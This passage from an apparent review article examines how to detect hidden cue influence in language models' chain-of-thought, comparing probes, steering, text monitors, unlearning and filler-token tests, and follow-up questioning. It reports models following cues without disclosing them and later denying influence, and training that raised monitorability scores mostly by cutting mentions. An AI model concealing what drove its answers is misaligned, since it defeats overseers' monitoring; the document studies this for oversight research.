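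Oddly, the Llama probe worked on wrong answers, although every trace it was trained on ended in a right one. One possible explanation is that, in both groups, the written reasoning did not produce the answer the model would have reached on its own. This is only an interpretation for the annotated traces, and for the switches it conflicts with Llama solving 59% of the problems on another attempt. When the researchers kept only the 47 problems that Llama failed twice more, the AUC was about the same, at 0.596, but no longer significant (p = 0.078). Label noise therefore probably didn't cause the transfer, but an AUC of 0.6 is too low for a useful detector.

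### Steering as a test of use

Passing these tests shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that a linear probe without a penalty on large weights can put much of its weight on directions in which activations hardly vary and which match the label only by chance. A chance match should disappear on new prompts, and swapping activations along the matching direction between two prompts shouldn't change the output in the predicted way.

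Steering the model along the probe's direction is a more common test. Since any large enough push can change an answer, the effect has to exceed that of random directions of the same length. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) calculates

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of random directions and k is how many of them had at least as large an effect. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p is 0.048. With one, it is 0.5.

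Angdembay and colleagues used only one random direction for comparison. Pushing Llama towards its direction for unfaithful errors changed 22% of 51 answers, compared with 8% for the random direction. An equally strong push the opposite way changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. They call these results weak evidence.

Steering along other directions had no visible effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a probe's direction for errors that carry through a trace produced about the same error rates as steering along random directions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe distinguished true statements from false ones with perfect accuracy, but small pushes along its direction produced no consistent change in the model's truthfulness. Those pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of the activations, so they may have been too weak.

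Steering has had clearer effects on whether a trace mentions the cue. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering recovered up to 46% of monitorability in reasoning models, with collateral effects below 5%. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests how widely such steering works, using three models and four kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option. Its main steering direction was the average activation in traces that mentioned the cue minus the average in traces that did not.

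Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. When the cue was a professor's opinion, mentions of the cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU and by 10 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Across all four cues on GPQA, they rose by 7 points. Mentions changed little in the other two models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. Steering directions built in four different ways had similar effects. On GPQA, a probe's accuracy at predicting mentions was unrelated to how well steering worked.

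The 7-point gain on GPQA is the net result of about 21% of Gemma-3 12B's traces gaining a mention and 14% losing one, averaged over the cues. Nguyen and colleagues note that Occhipinti and colleagues calculate recovery only over traces that were unfaithful before steering. By that measure, the GPQA result would be about 40%, since 53% of the traces had no mention before steering. Occhipinti and colleagues report low collateral effects, which suggests that their recovery involved much less loss. Nguyen and colleagues measure their gains against unsteered runs, so the gains don't show how much a random push of the same strength would achieve.

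Steering hardly changed how often the model chose the cued option. On GPQA, the rate went from 71% to 70%. On MMLU, it went from 32% to 35%, while the share of those runs that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The direction therefore seems to affect what the model writes about the cue more than whether the model follows it. This fits the OLMo write-up, in which the direction for influence predicted disclosure poorly.

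Testing whether a probe detects cue influence would take a different experiment. The experimenter would remove the probe's direction from the activations during cued runs and check whether the model follows the cue less often than when a random direction is removed. The OLMo write-up lists a steering test of this kind among its planned experiments.

A probe can still be useful if steering along its direction fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) could not correct a model's mistakes on medical questions by steering. But the probe predicted the mistakes better than five measures of uncertainty did (AUC 0.610), so it could help decide when to withhold an answer. A correlation is enough for detection if it also holds for the runs that need checking.

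### How strong the trace monitor was

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes beat GPT-5-nano, but this doesn't show that the activations contained information missing from the text. GPT-5-nano had both the prompt and the trace, and anyone with the reasoning model's weights could recompute every activation from that text. The important question is whether a monitor without the weights could find the same signal.

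Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made a fairer comparison by training a text monitor on the same labels as the probe. The model under test was a one-billion-parameter Llama that they had fine-tuned to follow a user's suggestion of the right answer. The table gives approximate average AUCs for detecting changed answers when the model wrote out its reasoning:

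| Monitor | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every answer that matches the suggestion | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B with instructions only | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Language model trained on the labels | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

In maths, reading the text was enough to detect the suggestion's influence. When the suggestion had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. In commonsense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for almost any option, and training the text monitor made little difference. Ferreira and colleagues then replaced the reasoning behind the changed answers with reasoning from unrelated questions. This created an obvious mismatch, and the text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

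The probe's lead on commonsense questions is evidence that activations can reveal more than a trained text monitor finds in the text, but the probe may not be detecting the suggestion's influence. By the end of fine-tuning, the model gave the suggested answer, which was always right, on at least 95% of questions. A changed answer then meant little more than that the model would have been wrong without the suggestion, and a probe could predict this by detecting whether the model knew the answer. Text monitors could also exploit something other than the reasoning, since a trained one still reached about 0.87 on maths with a version of the model that wrote no reasoning.

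More capable monitors don't necessarily get much more from a trace. GPT-5.6-Luna, which Gema and colleagues used, gained at most 0.02 in AUC from reading the trace as well as the answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking, a much stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano. They found that detection improved when they asked the monitored model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. The follow-up questions add evidence missing from the original trace, which a stronger monitor reading the same trace can't do.

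Detection also depends on whether the influence is explicit. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) found that a monitor caught 60 to 94% of changed choices when it was. When the same factors acted only through features of the task or context, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings. Adding realistic system prompts, of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, lowered detection to as little as 5%, though the factors still influenced the choices.

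Probes and monitors may also catch different cases. On Llama's wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between their probe's scores and GPT-4o-mini's, and combining the two worked slightly but significantly better than GPT-4o-mini alone. That result comes from 144 traces from one model, and they did not test a strong text monitor trained on the same labels.

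## How well the measures agree with behaviour and with each other

On Llama's wrong answers, a probe's scores were almost unrelated to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same traces. This can happen because each detector catches cases the other misses, or because at least one of them is mostly wrong. Three comparisons help distinguish these explanations: comparing a detector with the change in answers it was trained to predict, comparing methods that share no labels, and comparing any of these methods with statements about the cue in the trace. Good agreement in one comparison is weak evidence of good agreement in the others.

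### What a probe's accuracy measures

Researchers usually test a probe on flipped and agreeing runs from questions that were not in its training data. If it classifies 93% of them correctly, the activations contain something that predicts the label, and the probe has not just memorised its training questions. But the test labels, like the training labels, come from comparing cued and uncued answers. Researchers trained the probe to agree with this measure of behaviour, so its accuracy can't confirm that the labels identify the runs that the cue influenced.

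Suppose the label is right for 80% of runs and the probe matches the label on 93% of new runs. The probe is then right about the cue's influence in 73% of runs if all its mismatches occur where the label is right, and in 87% if they all occur where the label is wrong. If the mismatches are independent of the label's errors, the proportion is 0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.76. A probe with a reported accuracy of 93% could therefore be wrong in about a quarter of runs.

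An independent check needs evidence that wasn't used in training. For example, a researcher could train a probe on single pairs of runs and compare its scores with cue effects measured over 500 runs per prompt, as Guo and colleagues measured them.

### Comparing the probe with the trace

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared a probe's prediction with the trace in each run. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Qwen3-8B (with its thinking mode off) MMLU questions followed by a remark such as "I think the answer is (D)", which always favoured a wrong option. They labelled a run as influenced if the remark raised the probability of the cued answer by more than 0.1, and trained a linear probe to predict this label. They used Qwen3-32B to classify whether the trace showed any awareness of the remark.

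Their probes had held-out accuracies of 0.83 to 0.91 across this task and two others. According to the main text, the probes read activations at the last token of the cue, before the model has written anything, but according to the appendix they read them at the answer letter. The appendix is more plausible, because Hong and colleagues later label 16 responses to the same prompt separately, and all 16 have the same activations at the cue. A probe's task is easier at the answer letter, where it can detect whether the answer matches the cue.

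For Llama, the runs divided as follows:

| | Trace mentions the cue | Trace doesn't mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects influence | 10.8% | 27.0% |
| Probe detects no influence | 4.6% | 57.6% |

The probe and the trace agree in 10.8 + 57.6 = 68.4% of runs. This figure is high mainly because 57.6% of runs have neither influence nor a mention of the cue. Among the 37.8% of runs with influence, only 10.8 / 37.8 = 28.6% mention the cue.

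Hong and colleagues therefore use the macro F1 score, which gives runs with and without influence equal weight however common they are. They call it CoT-Interpretability Alignment. For each group, F1 is twice the number of agreements divided by that same number plus all the disagreements:

F1 (influence) = 2 × 10.8 / (2 × 10.8 + 27.0 + 4.6) = 0.406

F1 (no influence) = 2 × 57.6 / (2 × 57.6 + 27.0 + 4.6) = 0.785

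alignment score = (0.406 + 0.785) / 2 = 0.595

Llama's score of 0.595 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If Llama had mentioned the cue just as often (in 15.4% of runs) but regardless of the cue's influence, the score would have been about 0.47 and the raw agreement 58.4%. The observed agreement of 68.4% is about 24% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. The corresponding figure is 23% for Gemma and 17% for Qwen, although Qwen had the highest raw agreement, at 80.9%. The probe detected influence in only 13.8% of Qwen's runs, so most of the agreement came from runs where the probe detected no influence and Qwen did not mention the cue.

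### When a more open trace scores lower

The judge in this experiment checks whether the trace mentions the suggestion, not whether it discloses the suggestion's influence. Its instructions are to count any sign that the model knew about the suggestion, including an outright rejection. In one run, the suggested price of a lemon was $0.10. Qwen calculated $0.40 and added that the user's initial thought was incorrect, which the judge counted as a mention. If the probe correctly detects no influence in such a run, the alignment score treats the run as a mismatch, even though the trace is accurate.

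This matters most for reasoning models, which discuss the prompt at length. Hong and colleagues repeated the cue task with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always writes a long trace. The percentages below follow from their results:

| Model and text judged | Runs with influence that mention the cue | Runs without influence that mention it | Alignment score |
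|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 27% | 10% | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, trace and answer | 93% | 65% | 0.352 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, answer only | 31% | 19% | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trace and answer | 63% | 28% | 0.595 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer only | 22% | 3% | 0.623 |

With thinking on, Qwen's traces mentioned the cue in nearly every run that the cue had influenced. The share of all runs in which the probe detected influence but the trace didn't mention the cue fell from 10.1% to 0.5%. The alignment score fell too, because the traces also mentioned the cue in most of the runs that it had not influenced. Someone looking for hidden influence would still much prefer the thinking traces.

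A mention of the cue in Qwen's thinking trace is weak evidence of influence, since 65% of uninfluenced runs also contain one. A missing mention is stronger evidence against influence, since only 7% of influenced runs lack one, compared with 35% of the others. In the DeepSeek model's final answers, a mention is strong evidence of influence, but a missing mention is only weak evidence against it. However, Hong and colleagues had to exclude about half of that model's outputs because they contained no answer letter.

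The probe didn't transfer well from Qwen's outputs with thinking off to those with thinking on. Its macro F1 against the behavioural label fell from 0.920 to 0.775, and retraining raised it to 0.894. So a probe may need new labels even when the model's weights are the same and only the length of the trace has changed.

The classifier also affects what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers (a keyword detector, a combination of keywords and language models, and a Claude Sonnet 4 judge) and concluded that disclosure rates are not an objective property of a model. In *Lie to Me*, the looser and stricter checks gave different results on more than 40% of flipped runs under the professor cue, so no probe could match both on every run.

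### Agreement between the probe and flipped answers

Hong and colleagues also compared their probe with a simpler behavioural measure, whether the model switched to the cued option. In the best of three sets of runs, the two gave the same label to 92.7% of runs for Llama, 95.9% for Qwen and 93.7% for Gemma. Hong and colleagues say that these labels are not independent and that the agreement shows how well the probe reproduces what it learned. They describe the probe's training label as the change in probability in one appendix and as the switch in the answer in another. These two training labels probably coincide in most runs, because the answer's probability is usually close to 0 or 1 after a finished trace.

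In their multiplication task, the two measures agreed less often, on only 65% to 78% of problems. The first test changed a partial product that the model had written down and checked whether the sum changed with it. The second measured how strongly the model attended to the partial products while writing the sum. For Qwen, the agreement was 65.3%, slightly worse than the 66.3% that would result from labelling every problem as one where the model used its written steps. Even so, the measures were not fully independent, since Hong and colleagues had used results of the first test to choose which attention heads to measure in the second.

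### Using the score as a training reward

If a probe can detect influence, a developer might train the model to write traces that match the probe's output. Hong and colleagues tried this with several methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, worked best on the cue task. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another if its mention or omission of the cue matched the probe's output.

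DPO raised the alignment score from 0.595 to 0.689 for Llama, from 0.586 to 0.707 for Qwen and from 0.574 to 0.729 for Gemma. Accuracy without the cue fell by at most 0.015. The score also rose by 0.07 to 0.11 when it was computed from flipped answers instead of the probe. This is a useful check on whether the model learned to produce activations that score well on the probe without changing its behaviour.

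But the higher score came largely from fewer mentions. The most common change in Qwen, affecting 8.2% of test runs, was that the model stopped mentioning a cue that had not influenced it. No other change affected more than 3.3% of runs. Before training, the probe had detected unmentioned influence in 10.1% of runs, so at most about a third of those can have gained a mention. Most of the problem remained for a monitor looking for unmentioned influence, and remarks such as "your initial thought is incorrect" became rarer.

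Training on an unrelated task helped about as much. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", and rewarded traces that named the connecting person only if the probe detected that person in the activations. This raised the score on the cue task by 0.09 to 0.17, even though the training questions contained no cues. They interpret this as the models learning a general skill of honest reporting. The models may instead have learned to claim less about their reasoning, which would improve the score on both tasks. For Qwen, the main effect of training on the two-fact questions was also that traces stopped including something the probe had not found.

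### Two tests of silent traces

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results suggest that traces carry part of a cue's effect even when they don't mention it. They also took traces that their judge had classified as not disclosing the cue and applied two other tests, neither of which depends on whether a trace mentions it.

The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with three dots, keeps the cue in the prompt, and asks the model for its answer. The trace passes if the answer changes, because that means the model needed the trace to reach the cued option. The method comes from the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

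The unlearning test changes the model instead of the text. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues fine-tune the model to make one step of the trace less likely, with a penalty that keeps its other outputs close to what they were. They then ask the question again without the trace. If unlearning at least one step changes the answer, the trace passes. They take this as a sign that the model relied on the information in that step even when it didn't write it out. The test applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without its trace.

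Under the professor cue, with the question sets added together, the results were:

| Model | Silent traces | Pass the filler-token test | Pass the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 193 | 17 of 193 (9%) | not run |
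| Qwen-3-32B | 165 | 44 of 165 (27%) | not run |

Llama-3-8B has so few testable traces because most of its traces that didn't mention the professor contained no reasoning. They were empty or contained only a repeated end marker.

The filler-token and unlearning tests rank the models differently, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure fully captures faithfulness. However, the two tests hardly ever apply to the same traces. A trace passes the filler-token test if the answer changes without it, but qualifies for the unlearning test only if the answer stays the same without it. Consistent with this, replacing the trace with dots left the answer unchanged for 932 of Gemma's traces, and 985 qualified for unlearning. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 191 and 173. The tests therefore can't confirm each other on individual traces, and a trace counts as faithful for almost opposite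 reasons under the two tests.

The filler-token results also vary widely between cues and question sets. With the tag that marked an option as correct, Llama-3.3-70B gave the cued option for 658 of its 659 silent traces when three dots replaced the trace. With the professor cue, Gemma did so for all 83 of its silent traces on StrategyQA but only about half of those on ARC-Easy. So even for one model and one cue, the answer can depend on some traces and not others.

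Neither test checks whether a reader could learn about the cue from the trace.

### How much of the unlearning result is damage to the model

Fine-tuning a model to forget one sentence can disturb its other answers. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two controls, in which the model unlearned either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the real reasoning step with its words shuffled. The study used four question sets, without cues.

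For Llama-3-8B, 36.3% of traces passed when the model unlearned the real steps, compared with 22.1% when it unlearned irrelevant sentences and 24.7% when it unlearned shuffled words. If the effects simply add up, the content of the steps accounts for at most about 14 of the 36 percentage points. The difference between the real steps and the substitutes was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

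One reason for the high rate in the controls is that each trace has many chances to pass. The procedure unlearns each step in five rounds and checks the answer after each round, so a trace with five steps has 25 chances. If each chance had a 2% probability of changing the answer by accident, independently of the others, the trace's probability of passing would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The rounds aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that pass rates rose with the number of steps in both the original test and the controls.

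The result also depends on the strength of the unlearning. When Zaman and Srivastava were choosing a learning rate for Gemma on ARC-Easy, doubling it from 0.000005 to 0.00001 raised the pass rate from 26.7% to 80.0% and lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 96.5% to 88.6%. They followed Tutek and colleagues in selecting the strongest unlearning that preserved at least 95% of unrelated answers. The rule is reasonable, but a different one could have made most traces pass or most fail.

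The 22.1% cannot simply be subtracted from Zaman and Srivastava's results, because their prompts contained cues. A cue such as a professor's remark may leave two answers nearly tied, so that even slight damage to the model could change its answer. 84% of Llama-3-8B's traces passed, but Zaman and Srivastava would need to repeat the controls on the cued prompts to find out how many passed because of their content.

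### Testing the measures against known answers

To check whether such a test measures faithfulness, researchers need traces whose faithfulness they already know. One way to get them is to construct them, as Zaman and Srivastava did in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful to what the edited model had learned and one not.

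*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) presents tasks designed so that the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. In an invented example, a model could get a certain wrong sum only by forgetting to carry a digit. If its trace carries the digit and then gives that sum, the trace can't describe the calculation that produced it. The paper's benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled traces from ten models on 13 tasks.

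Most of the prominent faithfulness metrics tested performed close to chance. They also tended to favour one verdict and did worse on longer traces. The best metric for whole traces had an AUC of 0.70, and a different metric was best for individual steps, with an AUC of 0.59. Neither worked consistently across settings, and both took a lot of computing power. These results are consistent with *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, where a step-removal score ranked unfaithful traces above faithful ones.

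BonaFide's labels record whether the stated steps produced the answer, not whether a cue influenced it, so a metric that fails on BonaFide might still detect cue use. But Zaman and Srivastava use similar metrics to argue that many silent traces are faithful. If a metric separates faithful from unfaithful traces only slightly better than chance, a silent trace that passes it is not much more likely to be faithful than one that fails. Their mediation results don't depend on how well these metrics work, because mediation measures changes in the answer directly.

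### Asking the model afterwards

Asking the model might be the simplest way to find out whether a cue mattered. For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Mehta gave 11 models MMLU questions with cues to wrong options in December 2025, then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced their reasoning. In one example, the prompt asked GPT-5.2 to identify the Red Planet and added that a user who is usually right believed it was Jupiter. The model chose Jupiter, citing its Great Red Spot, and didn't mention the user. When Mehta asked afterwards, it acknowledged the remark and said it may have influenced its reasoning.

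Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of 1,908 responses but reported noticing it in 99.4% when asked. This gap doesn't establish deliberate omission, as Mehta describes it, because the cue is still in the conversation when the model receives the follow-up question. The model can find it then, whatever role the cue played earlier. The 20.7% is also not a disclosure rate, because the total includes responses in which the model ignored the cue.

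The question is leading. Mehta did not report asking it after prompts without a cue, but a related control suggests that the problem is serious. When told to look for hints before answering, models reported finding some in 68.2% of 220 prompts that contained none. In one case, Claude Opus 4 treated the wording of a question about the largest mammal as a hint towards the blue whale.

The important runs for detecting influence are those in which the model followed the cue without mentioning it. Mehta classifies 317 of these 382 runs as denials in the follow-up and only 65 as admissions. But about 99% of follow-up answers reported that the model had noticed the cue, so there should be only about 33 denials in total. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Perhaps the 317 replies acknowledged the cue but denied its influence. If so, asking would reveal influence in only 17% of these runs.

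Hao and colleagues' models also often failed to cite a reason inserted into their traces when asked about it. Guan and colleagues found that follow-up replies can still help a monitor. However, a model's "yes" to a leading question shouldn't count as confirmation that a probe is right.

### Which measures researchers have compared

The following table brings together the comparisons between measures. Several used prompts without cues, and only some looked specifically at silent traces:

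| Measures | Study | Models or sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and flipped answers | Hong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B, Qwen3-8B | Same label for 93–96% of runs; the probe learned from behavioural labels |
| Probe and mention of the cue | Hong and colleagues | The same three models | Same label for 68–81% of runs; 58–77% expected by chance |
| Probe and GPT-4o-mini's rating | *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* | Llama-3.1-8B, 144 traces with wrong answers | Correlation of 0.05 |
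| Probe and resampling | Duszenko and colleagues | Four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Balanced accuracy of 73–78% at the sentence that commits the model; the probe learned from resampling labels |
| Reader's rating and resampled importance of steps | Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, maths without cues | Score of 0.065 for the best untrained judge; guessing scores about 0.02 |
| Disclosure and influence measured by copying activations | *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* | 30 selected traces | Correlation of 0.006 |
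| Filler-token test and unlearning test | Zaman and Srivastava | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B | Can't be compared, since few traces that pass the first qualify for the second |
| Mention of the cue and follow-up reply | Mehta | 11 models | 20.7% mention it; 99.4% report noticing it when asked |
| Probe and mediation analysis | None of these studies | | Not compared |

The high agreement figures come from pairs in which one measure supplied the other's labels. Agreement between measures with separate origins was mostly weak, though the samples were often small and the measures did not always target the same thing. For example, a reader's rating of a step and a probe for cue influence could both be accurate yet unrelated.

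None of these studies applies a trained probe, mediation analysis and resampling to the same runs. Duszenko used probes and resampling together, but trained the probes on labels from the resampling. Zaman and Srivastava applied several methods to silent traces, but did not use a trained probe or resample from individual sentences. They reported how many traces passed each test, but not which ones.

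Mediation and resampling overlap by design because both use the result of moving a complete cued trace into the uncued prompt. That result is the last point on a transplant curve, and the indirect effect depends on it. A probe is the most independent of the three methods, provided that its labels come from neither of the other two.

A joint experiment would need to apply every method to each silent trace, because the methods' averages can match even when they pick out different runs. A probe that detects an early commitment to the cued answer should give its highest scores to runs that reach the same answer after three dots. If the probe instead detects gradual influence, its highest scores should go to runs whose traces raise the cued answer's probability when placed in the uncued prompt.
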